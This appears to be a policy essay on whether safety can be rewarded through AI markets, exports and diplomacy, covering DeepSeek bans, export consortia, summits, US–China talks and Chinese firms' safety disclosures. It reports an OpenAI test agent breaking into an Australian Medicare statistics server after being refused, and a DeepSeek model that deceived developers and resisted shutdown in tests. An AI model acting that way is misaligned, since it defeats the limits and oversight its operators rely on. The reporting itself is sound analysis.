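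Anthropic changed its conduct by promising to look for security risks and fix them, but it did so to satisfy the American government, not because a foreign customer had left for a safer competitor. The customers who complained wanted the model back whether or not it could still be jailbroken.

### Firms that chose Chinese models

Some of Anthropic's customers could use Chinese open-weight models instead, which no government can switch off. Adoption of these models by American companies, including Airbnb and Uber, surged at the same time as the June suspension, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*.

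The suspension can't explain all of this, because the trend began before it. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap. In December 2025 OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent in some weeks of late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter's users can change models with almost no effort, so these figures probably overstate the share among large companies, which have contracts and approval procedures.

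The companies that gave reasons mostly cited cost. CNBC attributed the shift to lower cost and comparable quality. Its examples included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose chief executive wrote about using Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7, and the startup Lindy, which moved to DeepSeek because its bills were rising sharply.

Four motives that people often run together would push a buyer in different directions:

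| Motive | What the buyer wants | Effect on demand for Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The cheapest model that does the job | Raises it |
| Openness | A model it can run, alter and keep | Raises it |
| Security | Data that a foreign government can't reach | Lowers it for apps hosted in China, but not for weights run at home |
| Safety | Resistance to misuse and loss of control | Mostly lowers it, judging by CAISI's tests |

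If safety had strongly motivated buyers, CAISI's first report on DeepSeek should have slowed the spread of Chinese models, or at least made buyers ask for better results. Neither effect appears in the reported reasons for adoption. The buyers were not necessarily reckless. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks in CAISI's tests, and a company like Coinbase would have to take hijacking seriously. An online marketplace that uses a model to answer customers has much less reason to ask whether it would help somebody make a pathogen, since the harm would fall mostly on others.

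Chinese supply isn't fully reliable either. Engadget cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed with domestic companies how to prevent the use of their AI overseas. A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, but it could lose access to later versions. A ban like the one in June may still push buyers toward open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove.

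### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments have been quicker than companies to reject a Chinese supplier. DeepSeek's chatbot app became popular worldwide in January 2025, and within weeks several governments had restricted it:

| Place | Date | Restriction | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek didn't adequately explain what it collected |
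| Taiwan | January 2025 | Government agencies may not use it | Leaks of information to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | Officials must remove it from government devices | Data collection and exposure to orders from a foreign government |
| South Korea | February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the regulator's advice | Transfers of personal data without consent |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
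| Czechia | July 2025 | Public bodies may not use it | Chinese authorities' possible access to data |

All six are security grounds because they concern who can get hold of data. None depends on whether the model gives dangerous advice or would resist its operators. DeepSeek would have met the same objections even with excellent safeguards against misuse if it had stored the same data in China, but few of them if it had run on a server in Prague or Canberra, even without any safeguards.

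South Korea's case comes closest to the full standard, but it falls short in the most important respect because it concerned data privacy rather than dangerous model capabilities. The regulator found that DeepSeek's app had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped these transfers in April 2025 and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after the market had closed. The regulator had made a specific demand and could check compliance by looking at where the app sent its data. A demand that a model be less likely to help with a biological attack would be much harder to verify.

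Italy later raised a complaint more closely related to safety. In June 2025 its competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent false information. This malfunction can harm people who rely on the chatbot for medical or legal information. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Italy influenced a foreign developer on a matter of safety, but through consumer law, and the main result was better warnings. Still, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was willing to change its product for Italy even though Italy is not a large market for it.

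The restrictions might have improved safety more if the governments had combined their demands. DeepSeek could satisfy South Korea by redirecting some data, and it could ignore Taiwan, where it was unlikely to win government business. No government offered to lift its restriction in return for better test results, so the company had nothing to gain abroad by improving them.

### Australia and the OpenAI agent

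Australia has also had to respond to a safety failure by an American supplier. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The website refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file.

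The damage was slight. The website held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the agent had clearly crossed a barrier that its operators had not told it to cross. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

Albanese was at least as angry about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face attack. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for public tips. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned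 of it nine days after it was sent. In a statement reported by ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and offered technical help.

The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents that involve AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation, and officials considered whether anyone had committed a crime. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected website. The breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

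None of these steps involved buying less from OpenAI or more from a competitor. Australia had treated DeepSeek differently, removing it from government devices in February 2025 because of what a foreign government might do with the data. When an American company's agent broke into an Australian government server sixteen months later, Australia responded with an inquiry and a plan for a law.

Some of the difference is reasonable. Removing a free chatbot from officials' phones costs almost nothing, whereas replacing a major supplier is expensive. The agent was an internal test system, not the product customers buy, so dropping the product would not have made a second intrusion less likely. Australia is also a close ally of the United States. If all the main developers have had similar accidents, or might be hiding them, a buyer can't protect itself by switching.

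The last of these reasons weakens premise 1 in general, because a customer can punish a safety failure only if it knows of a supplier that is less likely to fail. Legislation avoids this problem because it can impose the same duties on every supplier. If Australia's planned law requires prompt notice of such breaches, OpenAI will have to change its conduct to keep selling there. That would reward safety with access to the whole Australian market, but the government would be acting as a regulator, not as a customer choosing between rivals.

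### What the export programmes offer

Executive Order 14320 created a US government programme for selling American AI to foreign governments and companies, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Consortia of companies offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then the department had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The department had received 78 applications, and 19 companies lead the successful consortia, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

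The programme's publicity repeatedly appeals to trust. Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". In an earlier statement quoted by CyberScoop, he described American systems as "built on trusted hardware, secure data, and world-leading innovation". The programme's website, the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, tells buyers that the packages have been vetted.

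The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists four considerations for choosing packages: compliance with the programme's requirements, the goals of the executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and secure the software, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will meet. Companies from "countries of concern" can't join, and American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value.

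The four considerations don't include the safety of the model itself. The national security item mentions "other risk-mitigation considerations", under which an official could ask about dangerous capabilities or outside test results. But applicants don't have to submit such results, and a consortium gets no stated advantage for having an unusually safe model. Commerce already has an evaluator, CAISI, so it could have asked for a test report with each package.

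Rivalry, however, is part of the criteria. Each applicant must name its foreign competitors in the countries where it wants to sell. A proposal is generally stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The programme therefore directs help to the contested markets where a race to the top would have to take place, and competes there on security, financing and diplomatic support.

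It also tries to ease buyers' fear of dependence. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's own country can supply the models or most of the hardware, as a "National Champion Enterprise". Rubio's cable made a similar promise about infrastructure built by American companies: "They build it. It's yours." Both concessions concern reliability of supply, which suggests that American officials think foreign buyers worry more about that than about loss of control.

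Other American policies make the promise harder to believe. Commerce's chip rule, published the same week as the list of consortia, also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file certain reports. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore needs permission that an American competitor in the same country doesn't. The chosen consortia also get faster reviews of their export licences, so buyers in these countries now have a reason other than quality to choose an official package.

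Chinese companies also sell to governments, and at least one has marketed itself as responsible. In June 2025 OpenAI said that Zhipu, now Z.ai, was offering governments in Asia, the Middle East and Africa AI systems they could run themselves, and was presenting itself as a responsible Chinese alternative that was open to audit. OpenAI is a competitor and wrote this as a warning to Washington, so it had no reason to flatter Zhipu. If the description is accurate, Zhipu thought foreign officials would respond to claims about safety. But such a claim is only a pledge, and Z.ai published no safeguard results to support it when it released GLM-5.2.

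### What buyers would pay for safety

Purchases are a poor guide to what buyers want, because buyers who would pay for safety may never get the chance. Researchers can measure the preference more directly with a choice experiment, in which they show people many pairs of products that differ in several qualities and ask which product in each pair they would buy. From these choices, researchers can infer how much each quality matters to buyers. If people find one more point on a safety scale as attractive as a $5 price cut, their willingness to pay for that point is $5.

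König, Wurster and Siewert ran such an experiment with more than 1,000 people in Germany (*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, 2022). Participants chose between imaginary personal AI assistants, and would pay more for one that could explain itself but not for one that used less energy. An explanation helps the person who paid for it, while the benefit of lower emissions is spread over everyone. The benefit of protection against a catastrophe is also spread over everyone, so the result is discouraging for premise 1. The evidence is indirect, because the assistants did not differ in safety and the participants were consumers spending imaginary money.

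A better test would ask officials and company managers who buy AI to choose between pairs of models. The models would differ in price, capability, country of origin, guarantees of supply and the result of an independent safety test. All five are needed because researchers could otherwise conclude that a buyer rejected a Chinese model for being unsafe when the real reason was that it was Chinese. The researchers could also vary whether the safety result concerned a danger to the buyer, such as hijacking, or a danger to everyone, such as help with biological weapons.

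Procurement documents also provide evidence of what buyers demand. The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The version for high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives benefits, requires the supplier to manage risks, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. A public body that insists on these clauses will turn away suppliers that can't meet them, whichever country they come from. However, the clauses are voluntary and concern harm to the people affected by one system. They include little about how the developer contained its agents during training.

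Even buyers with strong preferences may be slow to act on them. In a mid-2025 survey of technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, only 11 percent had switched model suppliers in the past year. Two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

The worked example shows how many safety-minded buyers a race to the top would need. It assumed that every buyer preferred the Careful state and recognised it with probability q. Suppose instead that only a share σ of the market chooses on safety, and recognises the Careful state 90 percent of the time. The remaining buyers choose on price and capability, and the Fast state wins 60 percent of them because its models are newer. The Careful state's overall chance of winning a given sale is then

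0.9σ + 0.4(1 − σ) = 0.4 + 0.5σ.

This figure replaces q in the earlier inequality. If a fifth of the market chooses on safety, the figure is 0.5 and the Careful state gets no reward from the export market, because the sales it gains from safety-minded buyers only offset the sales it loses by being slower.

With the strategic prize at 100, Careful became the better choice when (q − 0.5)M was above 20, where q is the Careful state's share of export sales and M is the size of the export market. A market of 60 was enough when every buyer cared about safety. With mixed buyers, the Careful state needs to win more than 83 percent of sales in a market of 60, so about 87 percent of buyers would have to choose based on safety. In a market of 200, about 40 percent of buyers would be enough.

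These shares are far higher than the choices of Coinbase and the Australian and South Korean governments suggest, although the numbers in the example are invented and the real ones could be more favourable. Governments have one advantage over companies in raising the share of buyers who choose on safety. A company has to persuade its managers one at a time that safety is worth paying for, but a finance ministry can require an independent safety test in every public contract. Officials who would otherwise have looked only at the price then have to choose on safety too.

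## Safety as a source of standing among states

Governments can reward a state for safety by backing its proposals, admitting it to a group, or giving it information that they withhold from others. These rewards make up a state's standing. They could drive a race to the top, as sales could, if a state earns them by making AI safer. But a state can also gain standing by paying for a summit or giving technology to poorer countries, and neither makes a model less likely to cause harm.

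### What summits and organizations ask of states

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea and Britain led the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

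Later summit hosts gave other goals more weight than safety. On the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. India made development and wider access to AI the main themes of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

States have also competed to lead more permanent bodies. None of them asks much of its members on safety:

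| Forum | Host or leader | What a state must do about safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Britain, South Korea, France, India | Nothing binding, though it may endorse a declaration |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Britain, as coordinator since December 2025 | Have a public body that works on AI safety or evaluation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Nothing binding, since the plan only makes proposals |
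| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Nothing specific, though it must pay annual dues |

A signature on a summit declaration is a poor guide to a state's conduct. China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain refused, though their AI safety institutes had tested American models before release. One of the British government's objections was that the statement did too little about national security. Refusing did not visibly harm Britain's standing, since it became coordinator of the international network of such institutes ten months later.

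The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is more closely tied to safety because its members do technical work. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

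The new name describes a narrower job. Members develop common methods for measuring what advanced models can do and have published a document on best practice. Good methods could help buyers compare models, but no member has to test a model before its release or keep a dangerous one off the market. A state also doesn't need to belong to the network to lead a summit. India wasn't on the member list Britain published two months before the New Delhi meeting.

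China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan calls for risk testing and sharing information about threats, among much else. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more soon signed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia.

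Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the agreement article by article. Any state may apply, and the Council, the organization's decision-making body, approves applications without set criteria. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and can begin work once three states have ratified the agreement. Its purposes include addressing AI risks together. But the duties Magliveras describes are to pay annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and to give a year's notice before leaving, neither of which requires a member to test AI models.

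States have other reasons to join WAICO. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists WAICO's priorities as training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. Most members have limited technology, so WAICO offers them access to AI, much as China's vaccine exports offered doses to countries that had none.

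China gained a good deal of standing in return. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership. Xinhua is a state news agency and could be expected to report such praise, but 37 governments did sign, without asking for evidence that DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models were safe.

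Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the network that Britain coordinates. It can learn how to test models from one and look for suppliers through the other. The two memberships together would reward safety if Kenyan officials used those tests to choose among the suppliers, though neither organization requires this.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain is the strongest example of a state gaining influence through safety work. It has few frontier models of its own, since its best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. But its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

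Foreign companies work with the institute by choice. Several agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the institute early access. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June, and OpenAI did the same with o1 in December. Both companies signed agreements with the British government in 2025 that also cover the use of their models in public services.

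The companies get expert criticism from testers who don't work for a competitor. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Britain learns what a model can do before the public does, and it has a say in how other countries test. Its institute assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so American officials evidently find the institute's skills useful.

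This influence didn't protect British customers in June 2026, when Washington withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national. The order made no exception for Britain, an ally that had tested American models for more than two years. The institute's access is also fragile, because no British law requires developers to hand over their models.

Britain has earned its influence by measuring the safety of other countries' models, and would have earned just as much if British developers were reckless or if Britain had no developers. Competition for this kind of influence could still support a race to the top indirectly, by giving buyers more and better evidence about which models are safe.

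Britain and the United States competed to some extent at the start. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, and the US government announced its own on 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened. Rivalry may have affected the timing more than the decision, since President Joe Biden had already ordered federal work on AI testing on 30 October. Japan and Singapore set up institutes soon afterwards. China launched its own network in February 2025. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented the country abroad, so China had copied the part of Britain's approach that was visible to other governments.

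### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China could also reward each other, for instance by sharing test methods with a rival that takes safety seriously or by relaxing a restriction. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI:

| Meeting | Reported result on AI | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New government talks on AI safety | Whether the talks take place |
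| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", and a channel for warning of serious incidents | Whether the channel exists, though not necessarily how it is used |
| Shenzhen, November | Human control of AI, with a military pledge in the American account only | Almost nothing |

Some former American officials valued the talks mainly as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing. She said that talking gives Washington "visibility" into China's successes and failures, and that without it the United States would find China's vulnerabilities harder to understand, "much less how to exploit" them. On this view, talking to China is worthwhile however careless its laboratories are, so an invitation to the talks does not reward safety.

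The September agreement on an incident channel is the most practical result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether an accident like the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website would warrant an alert.

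The Chinese and US governments gave different accounts of their meeting in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Thorbecke found only that line on the subject in China's official account, with no mention of the military. Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and only Bessent described a limit on military use.

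Bessent described human involvement in military decisions in two ways in a single interview, both quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first statement would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. The difference matters in practice because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

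Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders couldn't verify it either, but they knew which decision it covered.

The talks brought China no obvious reward. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead, as The Straits Times reported. He said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the understanding is an example of negotiated cooperation rather than a race to the top.

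### Whether declarations lead to safer systems

Much of this record supports the objection that states gain standing by hosting meetings and making declarations, regardless of how safe their AI systems are. China attracted official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations to its July conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). A government that can gain influence by hosting a conference has little reason to delay a model for the same influence.

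Defenders of declarations can reply that critics at home and abroad later use them to hold governments to their word. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights, largely because it wanted the West to recognise Europe's post-war borders. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas describes how dissidents in Moscow and Prague set up groups to report violations, which Western governments then raised at follow-up meetings. The authorities jailed many of the dissidents, but Thomas argues that their movement helped bring down communist rule in Eastern Europe.

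Critics have also tried to hold AI companies to their pledges. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge that Google and other companies had signed in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of the model's safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but the parliamentarians could at least quote the pledge's text.

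A vague declaration may also help officials. Before the September meeting, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". Once both leaders have done so, a Chinese or American official can propose joint work on testing with less risk of seeming disloyal.

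The Shenzhen understanding created some of that space, but it gives critics much less to cite than the Helsinki Final Act did. An American senator could quote Bessent against a plan for weapons that start a major attack by themselves. Senator Mark Kelly, who introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, can now cite the administration's words in support of them. A Chinese critic can cite only Xi's general line about human control and an American official's television interview. If either military crossed the line Bessent described, a third country would have no shared text to cite against it.

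Both leaders could still announce progress in Shenzhen, which would be consistent with the objection. The reply would have much force only if they published the same sentence in both languages and defined a "major" military operation. They could do that at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expect to meet again.

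## What the safety commitments of Chinese and Western firms show

Chinese companies have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the pledge that British parliamentarians quoted in criticizing Google in 2025. Sixteen companies signed it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), six came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was Chinese. The Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax signed later, as did the American companies Magic and Nvidia.

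### What the companies promised

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its models before release and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised to explain how it would stay below those thresholds and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In the strongest clause, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds.

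However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. No outside body checks compliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the commitments as a flexible way for industry to form an informal consensus, not as a replacement for regulation.

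At the end of 2025, METR listed 12 companies with a published framework, all of them Seoul signatories. The list included nine of the 11 American signatories, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none of the three Chinese signatories.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the government, organised a similar pledge. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about how they manage safety, and study the dangers of advanced systems. The pledge covers subjects close to those in the Seoul text, but it doesn't ask companies to publish a threshold at which they would stop.

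The two pledges show that leading developers in both countries publicly accept some of the same duties, above all to test their models for serious risks and to tell outsiders something about how they manage those risks. The pledges also make it harder to claim that Chinese developers don't recognise the risks.

Signing a safety commitment doesn't establish that a company keeps it. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, should have had a framework by February 2025. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the main developers that December and found no public framework from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, published a framework a year later. Western firms can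 change their promises too, as Anthropic did when it weakened its pledge to pause.

The signatures are also poor evidence of a race to the top. The Seoul companies accepted a common text that two governments had arranged, and a company gains little over its rivals by signing the same text. The Chinese pledge came seven months later and covers much of the same ground, which suggests that its drafters borrowed from Seoul. It asks less of companies than the Seoul text does, whereas drafters trying to outdo Seoul would have asked for more.

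### What Chinese developers had published

Chinese developers had disclosed little despite these promises, according to an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It counted only specific results for a named model, such as tests of jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities, and ignored general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety.

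By this standard, 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a published result, and only nine (1.1 percent) had one by the day of launch. Thorbecke describes the 3.6 percent as releases "accompanied by" a safety report, but 22 of the 31 had no published result by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, The Indian Express reported.

The percentage is easy to misuse. SemiAnalysis gave every release the same weight, and Chinese developers often release one model in many sizes. A company that tests only the largest of ten versions and publishes the result scores one out of ten. The count also begins in 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities.

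Above all, there is no comparable American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some major models, but SemiAnalysis didn't count all their releases by the rules it used for Chinese models. The 3.6 percent figure therefore shows that disclosure was rare in China, but not how large the gap with the United States was. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, which is more useful for that comparison.

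Companies may have tested more than they disclosed. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Experts attributed the secrecy to Beijing's vigilance about AI, which made companies afraid of damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that American companies publish such reports partly to help them raise money. If she is right, investors reward American companies for being open about risk, but foreign customers do not.

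Three months later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had run safety tests before it released V3.2. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had tested only one of the two models or had tested both and not disclosed the second set of tests.

Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, duties that their American competitors lacked. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Chinese companies with stronger accountability in a few areas. However, a foreign buyer cannot learn from these labels or reports what harm a model could do if misused.

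### The measures of autumn 2026

By early December 2026, five of SemiAnalysis's nine companies had restricted a model, brought in outside testers, or both.

Tencent changed its tone the most visibly. When it opened the weights of a preview version of its Hy4 model in August, it advertised that the model had helped to improve its own training methods and evaluations. Tencent called this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop", a process that many safety researchers regard as a route to losing control of AI. At the full release on 4 November, the company emphasised restraint. Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent had restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. According to The Standard, the company filtered out material on writing exploits, reverse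 engineering and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

This filter will make Hy4 less useful to the penetration testers whom security teams hire to probe their own networks. But it suits a model with open weights, because downloaded weights don't include the developer's outer filters. A model that has learned little about exploits will remain poor at cyberattacks wherever it is run, unless the user trains it on the missing material.

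Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of break-ins, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. On launch day, Tencent (2026) planned to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days", so some customers could use Hy4 before they could read about its tests. The 81-page card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company according to Thorbecke. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reported that the evaluators were Fangcun AI and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up.

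Moonshot had already reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, on the risks of its open models in September, and reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing the weights in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret, because being able to charge for access gives a company a reason to keep its best model closed even if the model is harmless.

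DeepSeek paid Concordia to test its V4 Pro model and agreed not to change or block the findings. Developers often have power over what third-party testers publish, and the agreement removed that weakness. Concordia's report, published in late November, was not especially flattering. V4 Pro showed a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, and in some tests it resisted attempts to shut it down. The August version was substantially safer than the April one, but *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reported Concordia's warning that skilled users could get around the safeguards behind the improvement.

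| Company | What it did | What it still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Filtered Hy4's training data and published outside evaluations | Whether its next model gets the same treatment |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | How large the reduction is and how long it lasts |
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages | What a review must find to stop the next stage |
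| Alibaba | Added guardrails and kept a stronger version closed | When to open that version, and for what reason |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an evaluation without a veto, then set rules for future models | Where its red lines are and how far below them is safe |

Most of these measures apply to only one model. Tencent could train its next model on exploits without breaking any promise, though it would have to explain the change. Only DeepSeek is known to have adopted a standing rule.

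### DeepSeek's rule for open weights

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will classify each new model separately in each area. A model with unremarkable general scores can still face strict conditions if it is good at hacking.

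The levels depend on how the model compares with other companies' models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions:

| Level | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to the strongest open-weight model or better, but below the global frontier | Compare the risk with its red lines, apply strict safeguards and get explicit approval. Before publishing weights, test the model without safeguards and consider a staged release |
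| L3 | At the global frontier or above it | Compare the risk with its red lines, and keep the weights private unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety |

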